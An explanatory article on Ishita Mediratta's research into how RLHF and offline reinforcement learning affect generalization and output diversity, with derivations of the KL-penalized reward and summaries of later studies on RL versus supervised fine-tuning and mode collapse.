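# Ishita Mediratta's research on generalization and output diversity in RLHF and offline reinforcement learning

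## Who is Ishita Mediratta, and what questions does this research ask?

Ishita Mediratta is a machine-learning researcher at Meta. Much of Mediratta's published work concerns generalization, a trained system's ability to handle situations it did not encounter in training. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, accepted two of Mediratta's papers on the subject for its 2024 meeting.

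One paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compares two ways of making large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns from the scores that a second model, built from people's judgments, gives its answers. RLHF produced better answers than SFT on new inputs, but the answers were less varied. The other paper, *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024), studies agents that play video games or shop on a simulated website. It found that agents do worse in new environments if they learn from a fixed set of recordings than if they learn by acting.

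Both questions come from ordinary engineering decisions. By 2023 developers had used RLHF for ChatGPT and Claude, but almost all studies of the method had tested models on the same kind of input they were trained on, so nobody knew which stage of training made models behave well on unfamiliar requests. Variety matters to anyone who wants ten different story ideas from a model, or many different attacks for testing another model. Training agents on recordings is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, such as in a hospital or on a road. But the standard datasets mostly came from a single environment, such as one Atari game, and researchers tested their agents in that same environment.

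### Career

Mediratta studied computer science at BITS Pilani, an Indian university, and spent a year at Carnegie Mellon University writing an undergraduate thesis with Katerina Fragkiadaki on 3D computer vision and language grounding (connecting words to the objects they refer to). In September 2021, Mediratta started an AI residency in London at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, working with Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel on the generalization of reinforcement learning agents. Mediratta then moved to FAIR in New York to build foundation models (large general-purpose models) for multimodal data, such as combinations of text and images. These details come from Mediratta's website as of September 2025.

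In papers from 2026, Mediratta's research shifts again, toward how large models train and toward AI agents that do machine-learning research. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, including Mediratta, 2026) studies a way to measure, with little computation, how large a training step a model can take before its error rises, and applies it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. Mediratta also co-wrote AIRS-Bench with many others, according to the full author list in the references of *ForeSci* (2026), a paper on how well AI agents judge research directions. AIRS-Bench consists of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from state-of-the-art papers. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on one powerful graphics processor, but no starter code.

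*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), another paper Mediratta co-wrote, returns to generalization, this time in research agents. Its agent writes many candidate programs and keeps the ones that score well on validation data. Earlier agents of this kind had seemed to overfit, because the longer they searched, the less their validation scores carried over to the final test. The team fixed the evaluation data in advance and hid its labels from the agent, and concluded that noise in the evaluation had caused the apparent overfitting. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 6 of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks.

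The curvature paper lists Mediratta's affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the AIRA2 paper, from March 2026, lists it as FAIR. Meta made FAIR part of Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so the different affiliations don't necessarily mean she changed jobs.

Mediratta listed only Meta as an affiliation on both ICLR papers, but several co-authors listed University College London (UCL). Robert Kirk and Edward Grefenstette did so on the RLHF paper, and Minqi Jiang and Raileanu listed both UCL and Meta on the offline learning paper. The connection is through UCL's reinforcement learning group, DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), where Rocktäschel is a professor. The lab announced the RLHF paper among its ICLR acceptances, presumably because Kirk was a doctoral student there. Its member list, as of February 2026, includes Kirk and Jiang as past doctoral students and Raileanu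 as faculty. It does not include Mediratta, whose website mentions no UCL degree or post.

### What Mediratta contributed

According to the RLHF paper's contribution statement, Kirk led the project, set its direction, designed and ran most of the experiments and wrote much of the text, partly during an internship at Meta. Mediratta "assisted with programming and running the RLHF training experiments" and, like all the authors, helped discuss the experiments and edit the paper. The training work was mainly for the summarization half of the study, for which the team trained its own models. For the other task, following general instructions, the team used finished models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project by other researchers.

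Mediratta had a much larger role in the offline learning paper, as joint first author with Qingfei You, also at Meta. The paper lists the two as equal contributors.

Mediratta had already led a paper on generalization, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), at the 2023 Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs). It fixed problems with PAIRED, a method in which a "teacher" network invents training levels, such as mazes or race tracks, and earns reward when one student agent does well on a level and another does badly. In practice, the teacher tended to settle on a narrow range of levels, and the weaker student could stop learning. The researchers added a bonus for exploration, changed the teacher's search procedure, and added a training term that made the weaker student copy the stronger one. With these changes,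 PAIRED matched or outperformed the best rival methods.

Mediratta's public record is technical and contains no stated views on AI risk or policy.

### Teaching a model to summarize

In one task from the RLHF study, a model learns to summarize Reddit posts and then has to summarize news articles. This task is the clearest example of the ideas behind both ICLR papers.

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that picks the next action based on the current situation. Here the model is the policy, the next token is the action, and the situation is the post plus the summary so far. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the policy produces summary y when given post x.

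Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that had learned only to continue web text. For SFT they used about 120,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by a person. SFT adjusts the model so that each word of the human summary becomes more probable, given the post and the earlier words of that summary. In symbols, it minimizes

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

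where yₜ is the t-th word. Nothing in this formula refers to quality. A lazy human summary pulls on the model just as hard as an excellent one, and the model gets no verdict on the summaries it would have written itself.

A reward model supplies that verdict. It is trained on about 64,000 comparisons, collected for an earlier study, in which hired annotators marked the better of two summaries of the same post. People often find it easier to choose between two summaries than to write a good one. The reward model starts as a copy of the base language model with an extra output that produces a single score, RM(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training pushes the preferred summary's score above the other's. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the two scores, so a difference of one point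 means a chance of about 73 percent.

RLHF then continues training from the SFT model. The policy writes its own summary of a post and receives the reward

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)).

Here π_RL is the policy in training, π_SFT is the frozen SFT policy it started from, and RM(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case, it is the average of the logarithm of π_RL(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x) over summaries sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favors summaries that the SFT policy would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

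Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, based on earlier summarization research and their own trials. If the trained policy becomes a thousand times more likely than the SFT policy to write a certain summary, that summary adds about 0.35 to the penalty (0.05 times the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9). The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the summary at least that much higher than the alternatives. Without any penalty, the policy could learn to produce text that the reward model overrates, a failure known as overoptimization. The policy would hardly improve on SFT if the penalty were too large.

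This penalty is light. The policy that exactly maximizes the average reward multiplies each SFT probability by e raised to the power RM(x, y)/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies a summary's odds against another summary by e²⁰, or about 485 million. On the scale described above, a one-point gap means that 73 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring summary. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the objective still favors concentrating probability on a few top-scoring summaries.

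Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy. For each summary the policy writes, PPO compares the reward with a running prediction of what the policy usually gets in that position. It makes the chosen words more likely if the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. It also limits how much any one batch of summaries can change the policy, since a large step based on a few lucky samples could wreck the model. This stage needs only posts and the reward model, not human-written summaries.

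Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training the SFT model. The SFT model generates N summaries of a post, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16 and included the method as a kind of control. Best-of-N and RLHF share a reward model, so if both differ from SFT in the same way, the reward model is the likely cause, and if they differ from each other, reinforcement learning is the likely cause. Best-of-N takes less compute than RLHF to train but more to use, because the system has to generate 16 summaries every time a user wants one.

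### Testing on something new

Testing whether any of these models has learned to summarize, rather than just learned the habits of Reddit, requires text from another source. The in-distribution test used posts from the same Reddit collection that the model had never seen. The out-of-distribution test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary. Summarizing these articles takes the same skill, but they differ from Reddit posts in nearly every other way, including their tone and how they present facts. Performance on each set was the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

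The generalization gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. If a model beat the reference on 60 percent of Reddit posts and 45 percent of news articles (invented figures), its gap would be 15 points. A smaller gap means that more of the skill transferred, but the model may still be worse. A model that won 30 percent of the time on Reddit and 28 percent on news would have a gap of only 2 points, yet it would summarize both worse than the first model. The gap and the out-of-distribution score can therefore rank two training methods differently, so a claim that one method "generalizes better" depends on which measure it uses.

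The offline learning paper applies the same kind of test to agents. Its simplest method is behavioral cloning, in which a researcher records an expert, such as a skilled player in a maze game, and stores each situation with the action the expert took. Training then makes the policy more likely to take the recorded action in that situation. SFT uses the same formula, with the post and the words so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

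Behavioral cloning also has a familiar weakness. The recordings only cover situations the expert got into, so a policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation where it has no example to copy. Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings too, but it uses the rewards stored in them to tell good actions from bad ones. Online reinforcement learning instead lets the agent act during training, so it learns from the results of its own mistakes. RLHF with PPO is online in this respect because the policy learns from summaries it has just written, although the reward model that grades them was trained on a fixed set of human comparisons.

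## Does RLHF handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning?

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or unfamiliar, in the study by Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors. There is weaker evidence that RLHF also loses less performance when the inputs change. This loss, called the generalization gap, was clearly smaller for RLHF on only one of three unfamiliar test sets.

### How the tests worked

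For summarization, Kirk and colleagues used the LLaMA models and the Reddit and news tests described above. For instruction following, they used the AlpacaFarm models, which also start from LLaMA 7B. AlpacaFarm's SFT model learned to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Its reward model learned from people's comparisons of the SFT model's answers.

The in-distribution test for this second task used new instructions made the same way as the training set. The two out-of-distribution tests were AlpacaEval, which collects instructions from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which the team created for the study. Sequential Instructions consists of requests with several connected steps. For example, one is to summarize the Cold War, its outcome and its significance today, and another is to sort five emotions into two categories and defend the choice.

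GPT-4 judged both tasks by comparing each answer with a reference. People wrote the reference summaries, but text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers for instruction following. The AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, so even a perfect imitation would win only about half the time. RLHF doesn't have this limit, which may explain some of its absolute lead.

The team tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge on summary comparisons that people had already labeled. It agreed with the human choice 71.7 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5 percent on news. Human annotators agree with each other at similar rates, roughly 70 and 66 percent.

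### What the measures show

In summarization, best-of-16 sampling did best on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news, and the size of the drop, called the generalization gap, was similar for each.

The reward model seems to have generalized well from Reddit to news. It predicted the human preference 75.8 percent of the time on Reddit and 71.6 percent on news, and the lower agreement among human annotators on news would produce a drop of about that size. The best-of-16 results are consistent with this. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among 16 summaries written by the SFT model, so it is limited by the quality of those summaries. If the reward model had also become worse at choosing, best-of-16 should have had a larger gap than SFT, but the two gaps were the same.

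On all three instruction-following test sets, RLHF did better than best-of-16, and both beat SFT. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order of the top two changed between tasks, but noted that the tasks and training procedures differ. The generalization gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but on Sequential Instructions RLHF's was much smaller than SFT's.

The team also had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers from two models. RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 percent from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, so by this measure RLHF generalized slightly better even where the gaps were equal. But best-of-16, without any reinforcement learning, improved against SFT by about the same amount, which suggests that the gain came from the reward model.

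In the paper's abstract, Kirk and colleagues make a stronger claim than these results support, writing that "RLHF generalises better than SFT to new inputs", particularly when the new inputs are very different from the training data. In the discussion section, they call the results "mixed" once the measures control for performance on familiar inputs, with RLHF similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. In the conference slides, *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues report a larger generalization gap for SFT without that caveat.

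The claim that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs differ more from the training data rests mostly on Sequential Instructions. News articles are also very different from Reddit posts, and RLHF showed no such advantage there. Answer length may also have contributed, because the RLHF models tended to write longer answers, which are more likely to cover every step of a multi-step request. GPT-4 may also rate longer answers higher regardless of their content. The study doesn't separate these possibilities from better generalization.

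A second set of summarization experiments used OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models trained on one set of Reddit posts and were tested on another. The three splits went from short posts to long ones, from more negative posts to more positive ones, and from one relationships forum to all the other forums. At the largest size, best-of-N (with N = 64) did best on all three splits, followed by RLHF and then SFT. RLHF's generalization gap also shrank more clearly than SFT's as the models grew. However, another reward model scored the summaries, and it was trained on the same collection of human comparisons as the one used for RLHF. It probably shared some of that model's errors, which would favor RLHF and best-of-N over SFT.

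### An example where the judges disagree

A small test in the paper shows how much the results can depend on the judge. Kirk and colleagues took 25 inputs from each summarization test set and had both GPT-4 and people compare the RLHF and SFT summaries with the references. Two people labeled each comparison. The win rates below are from the paper, and the gaps are the differences between them.

| Judge | Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
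|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| People | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 points |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

In GPT-4's evaluations, SFT's performance fell twice as much as RLHF's on news, but in the human evaluations it fell less. The human judges rated the two methods equally on news, while GPT-4's ratings strongly favored RLHF.

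These results don't show which method transfers better, because the sample is far too small. GPT-4's 8 percent is 2 wins out of 25. A win rate of 40 percent on 25 inputs has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 10 points. The difference between the two gaps combines the errors of four win rates. If those errors are independent, GPT-4's 16-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points. The human judges' 8-point difference in the other direction has a standard error of 13 to 19 points, depending on how far two people's verdicts on the same summary count as separate evidence. GPT-4 even rated the methods equally on Reddit in this sample, although RLHF was ahead on the full test.

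The example does show that the larger check of GPT-4 doesn't rule out bias against one method, because a judge can agree with people 70 percent of the time and still be systematically harsher on that method in the other 30 percent. Ruling it out would require human ratings of the RLHF and SFT outputs on many more inputs.

### Why RLHF might transfer better

Kirk and colleagues cited two possible explanations but offered no theory of their own. One explanation comes from research on adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from an expert's. Like RLHF, and unlike behavioral cloning or SFT, this method trains the policy in situations created by its own actions.

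Kirk and colleagues say this research shows that adversarial imitation often generalizes better than cloning, but the paper they cite has mixed results. In *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) proved that a basic version of adversarial imitation needs more expert data than cloning in some problems, and can do badly even in situations the expert demonstrated. In other problems, it does well in situations the expert never demonstrated and needs far fewer demonstrations.

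The analogy also covers only part of the question. RLHF exposes a model to its own half-written summaries during training, but these are still summaries of Reddit posts. The model could learn to recover from a poor first sentence without learning anything about news.

The other explanation comes from an essay by the language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023), which credits a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Goldberg argues that SFT can train a model to make up answers. When the training data contains a factual question and its correct answer, SFT trains the model to use what it has learned if it has already learned the answer, but otherwise trains it to state something plausible whether or not it has learned the facts. Developers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and made-up ones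 tend to score badly in the long run if the scorer can spot them.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. When the answer is in a text given to the model, as in summarization, Goldberg considers supervised training very effective. This fits the RLHF study's results fairly well, since the gap favored RLHF on Sequential Instructions, where many requests require knowledge, but not in summarization. Goldberg also warns against training a public model on the answers of an OpenAI model that knows different facts, which is how AlpacaFarm made its SFT model. But if the argument were right, RLHF should also have had an advantage on the factual questions in AlpacaEval, where the gaps were equal. Kirk and colleagues tested neither explanation.

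### Later comparisons of RL and SFT

The later debate mostly concerns reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. This method needs no reward model or human comparisons, so the results don't apply directly to RLHF.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) set off the debate with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. RL and SFT started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

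| Task under the new rule | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are percentages of correct steps. RL also did better when only the images changed. For example, training on New York routes with RL raised performance on routes in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1 percent.

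In the card game, RL helped most when the model could revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. Performance under the new rule rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one. RL failed completely on a base model with no SFT because the model's rambling answers produced no usable reward. It also could not fix a model that had received too much SFT. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which plain SFT followed by RL, the same sequence as in RLHF, outperformed more elaborate combinations once researchers had fixed bugs in the training software.

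SFT's fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent seems to come more from failing to read the new instruction than from failing to learn navigation. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They first reproduced the collapse. Then they told the SFT model to answer with numbers instead of "up" and "down", but accepted only the old words. The model scored almost as well as on its training task, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction, which had never varied in training.

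Lin and colleagues gave each Sokoban example random words for the four directions and stated their meanings in the prompt, and the SFT model then followed new instructions well. Adding examples with written-out reasoning also helped it with harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. But the reasoning examples came from a model the team had already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying behavior learned through RL. Lin and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended or creative writing, which is closer to what RLHF is for.

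Other work also suggests that the training setup matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the studies behind the slogan differed in training length and in whether the examples included long reasoning. It adds that many comparisons measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that handle images, but proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT data.

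The amount of data matters as well. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 solutions, one per problem, did worse than RL, which had learned from eight attempts at each problem. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had seen, about 39,000. It did about as well as RL when it used all the attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT did better than RL when 90 percent of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from a larger model, so here too the best SFT data depended on running RL first.

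The RLHF study did not match the data either. Its RLHF summarizer benefited from 64,000 human comparisons that SFT never used. Kirk and colleagues could have matched the data more closely by sampling many summaries per post and training the SFT model on the ones the reward model scored highest. They used best-of-16 only to choose answers at test time, so their results can't show whether SFT with better data would have caught up.

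Theory has not settled the question. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on how far an RLHF policy falls short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and are a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and that the training prompts cover those features well enough. It applies only to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it doesn't cover a move from Reddit to news. It also gives no bound for SFT, so it can't show which method generalizes better.

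RL can also make performance on new inputs much worse. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case using checkable rewards. They used SFT to teach a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to behave as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels.

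The team then ran RL only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40 percent to zero. Because behaving as Alice earned the reward, RL made the model do so almost every time, which included refusing questions with label B. Training never penalized those refusals because it included no label-B questions. Natural failures may not look like this one, but RLHF has the same limitation, since its reward model scores only answers to the training prompts.

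## Does RLHF make a model's outputs less varied?

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about strange repetition in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When janus asked the model "are bugs real?", it replied almost every time that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99 percent. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while OpenAI's base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, changed little at 1.4, and at 1.9 the replies broke down into nonsense.

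janus blamed RLHF, and put it in the post's original title. Then several sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, so janus changed the title and added a correction. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), noted that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. It also found more collapse in this model than in RLHF models.

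Two other examples in the post did involve reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano told janus about a model that OpenAI had trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Another OpenAI model, over-trained to summarize Reddit posts, wrote every summary to the same template, typos included. Both cases are extreme, so they don't show what ordinary RLHF does.

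### Three measures of variety

Kirk and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes outputs less varied by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and scored the summaries' variety in three ways.

The simplest measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of summaries, relative to the number expected by chance for that much text. Sixteen identical copies would score roughly 1/16 (0.06). The second measure uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of summaries, so it is zero if they all mean the same thing.

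The third measure uses a model that classifies whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Contradictions between summaries raise the score and entailments lower it, so the score can be negative.

Each measure gives a per-input and an across-input score. Per-input diversity is the diversity among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the diversity among summaries of different posts, taking one from each. A model that always writes the same summary of a given post has no per-input diversity, but its summaries of different posts can still differ. The wedding-party model would also score low across inputs.

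### What the summarization models showed

In the LLaMA models, RLHF produced much lower per-input diversity than SFT, in both word sequences and meaning, and slightly lower across-input diversity. The results for the older OPT models, averaged over the three ways of splitting the Reddit data, show how large the difference can be.

| OPT model | Compared summaries | Measure | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
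| 6.7B | Same post | Word sequences | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 6.7B | Same post | Meaning | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 6.7B | Same post | Entailment | −1.54 | 0.06 |
| 1.3B | Different posts | Meaning | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 6.7B | Different posts | Meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest RLHF model wrote 16 nearly identical summaries of the same post. But its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's, so it had not collapsed into one answer for everything. Kirk and colleagues call their result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs. The OPT scores support this claim only for the smaller models, where the differences are mostly modest.

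With LLaMA, best-of-16 sampling had across-input diversity similar to or higher than SFT's on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain RLHF's lower score. However, the main per-input comparison, where the loss of diversity is large, includes only RLHF and SFT.

The finding also comes entirely from summarization. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference. The team suspected that the measures suit short texts, and noted that RLHF's longer answers could distort the scores. For LLaMA, the entailment measure showed no meaningful difference even in summarization. The team did not have people judge how varied the outputs were.

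### Why the reward favors a few answers

The RLHF reward itself gives one reason to expect less variety, because the policy that maximizes it favors a few top-scoring summaries. For a single post, a policy π earns on average

Σ π(y) RM(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_SFT(y)).

To derive the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) · exp(RM(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the score gives RM(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_SFT(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the average reward turns it into

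β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. At β = 0.05, the setting in the study, the best policy is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write the first as the second. If these were the only two options, it would write the first 98 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. At β = 0.2, the split would be 73 to 27. Yet a gap of 0.2 means only about 55 percent of people prefer the first summary, a split the policy would match at β = 1.

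The formula doesn't fully explain why outputs become less varied. Two summaries with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under SFT, so an exact optimum would preserve variety among equally scored summaries. The formula also describes one post at a time, so it would explain sameness across posts only if the reward model favored the same style or content across them.

### A stronger penalty lowered variety

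Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarizers with several values of β and found that a stronger penalty reduced per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. A larger β should instead have made the output more varied by keeping the policy closer to SFT, and they offered no explanation for the result.

Training may have stopped far from the optimum. The penalty on a sampled summary is low when SFT is likely to write that summary, so a policy can reduce its penalty by writing only a few typical summaries. The optimal policy would still spread probability across SFT's whole range, but PPO reinforces only what it samples, so it might settle on the typical summaries before reaching the optimum. This would explain the loss of both variety and quality, but nobody has shown that it happened. Checking would require the final divergence from SFT for each value of β, and repeated runs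 to rule out chance.

### Counting only good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among outputs that were good enough, because a bad model can produce highly varied text by generating random words. They wrote 108 programming tasks that each described an input but left the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always gave the same results. The team also used 100 story prompts, with a language model judging quality and similarity.

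Models trained with RL wrote less varied programs than SFT models by a standard similarity measure, but more varied programs and stories by the measure that included quality. The differences on the second measure were about 2.5 standard deviations for programs and 2.8 for stories. Models trained on preferences generally produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to produce more distinct ones overall. In an invented example, an SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all different, while an RL model writes 28 valid programs of 15 different kinds.

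Some of SFT's variety in the summarization study may likewise have come from poor summaries, which Kirk and colleagues did not filter out. But filtering can't add variety to the RLHF model's summaries. When the largest OPT model was trained with RLHF, its 16 summaries of a post were nearly identical, so SFT would need only two or three good, distinct summaries to be more varied.

The share of lost variety that comes from removing mistakes seems to depend on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the variety of all answers with that of correct answers in the Olmo 3 family of open models. When they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of basic coding problems.

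### SFT and chat formatting as causes

Comparing RLHF only with SFT misses any variety that SFT has already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the change in variety at each stage of training. According to EleutherAI's summary of the paper, SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and of finished answers.

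Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's outputs at each training stage, using 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in variety of meaning, in percentage points of the base model's score. The middle stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The RL stage has no KL penalty.

| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
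|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Base model with RL only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety in the reasoning model, whose SFT data was 2.3 million worked solutions by just two AI models. The chat model started from the reasoning model's SFT version, and further SFT on answers from more sources restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove. This may explain why RLHF looked so much worse than SFT in the earlier study. Its SFT summarizer had learned from summaries by many Reddit users, so it probably still had plenty of variety to lose.

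The prompt's format also affects how varied the outputs are. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with special markers for the start and end of the user's turn. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same requests with and without the template, on nine tasks. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template raised the score for variety in meaning from 0.20 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.40 to 0.51 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had been trained with SFT but not RLHF. So the template can narrow a model's output even without RLHF. These scores don't measure quality, and some of the extra variety may come from worse answers.

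The template result shows that a model can retain variety that doesn't appear in its usual format. Karouzos and colleagues changed the format in a different way, by making the Olmo reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning first. This lowered accuracy but recovered almost no variety. They concluded that training had built the loss of variety into the model's weights.

### Collapse with checkable rewards

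Variety also shrinks in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers. Researchers usually measure this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether a model can find a solution in 256 tries.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts at each math problem. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks barely rose, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

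They attribute this to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise Pass@256, but it still shifts probability toward the solutions the model already samples most. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

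The team's full method gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it matched the base model's Pass@256 of 78.5 percent, while a standard RL method fell to 68.7. But its Pass@1 was 37.1 percent, lower than the 39.6 of GRPO, another common RL method. The study used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

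This kind of training uses no human preferences, so preferences can't be the only cause of collapse. RL isn't the only cause here either. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that during SFT on reasoning tasks, Pass@1 rises but Pass@k falls quickly, and that later RL doesn't restore Pass@k.

### Training for quality and variety together

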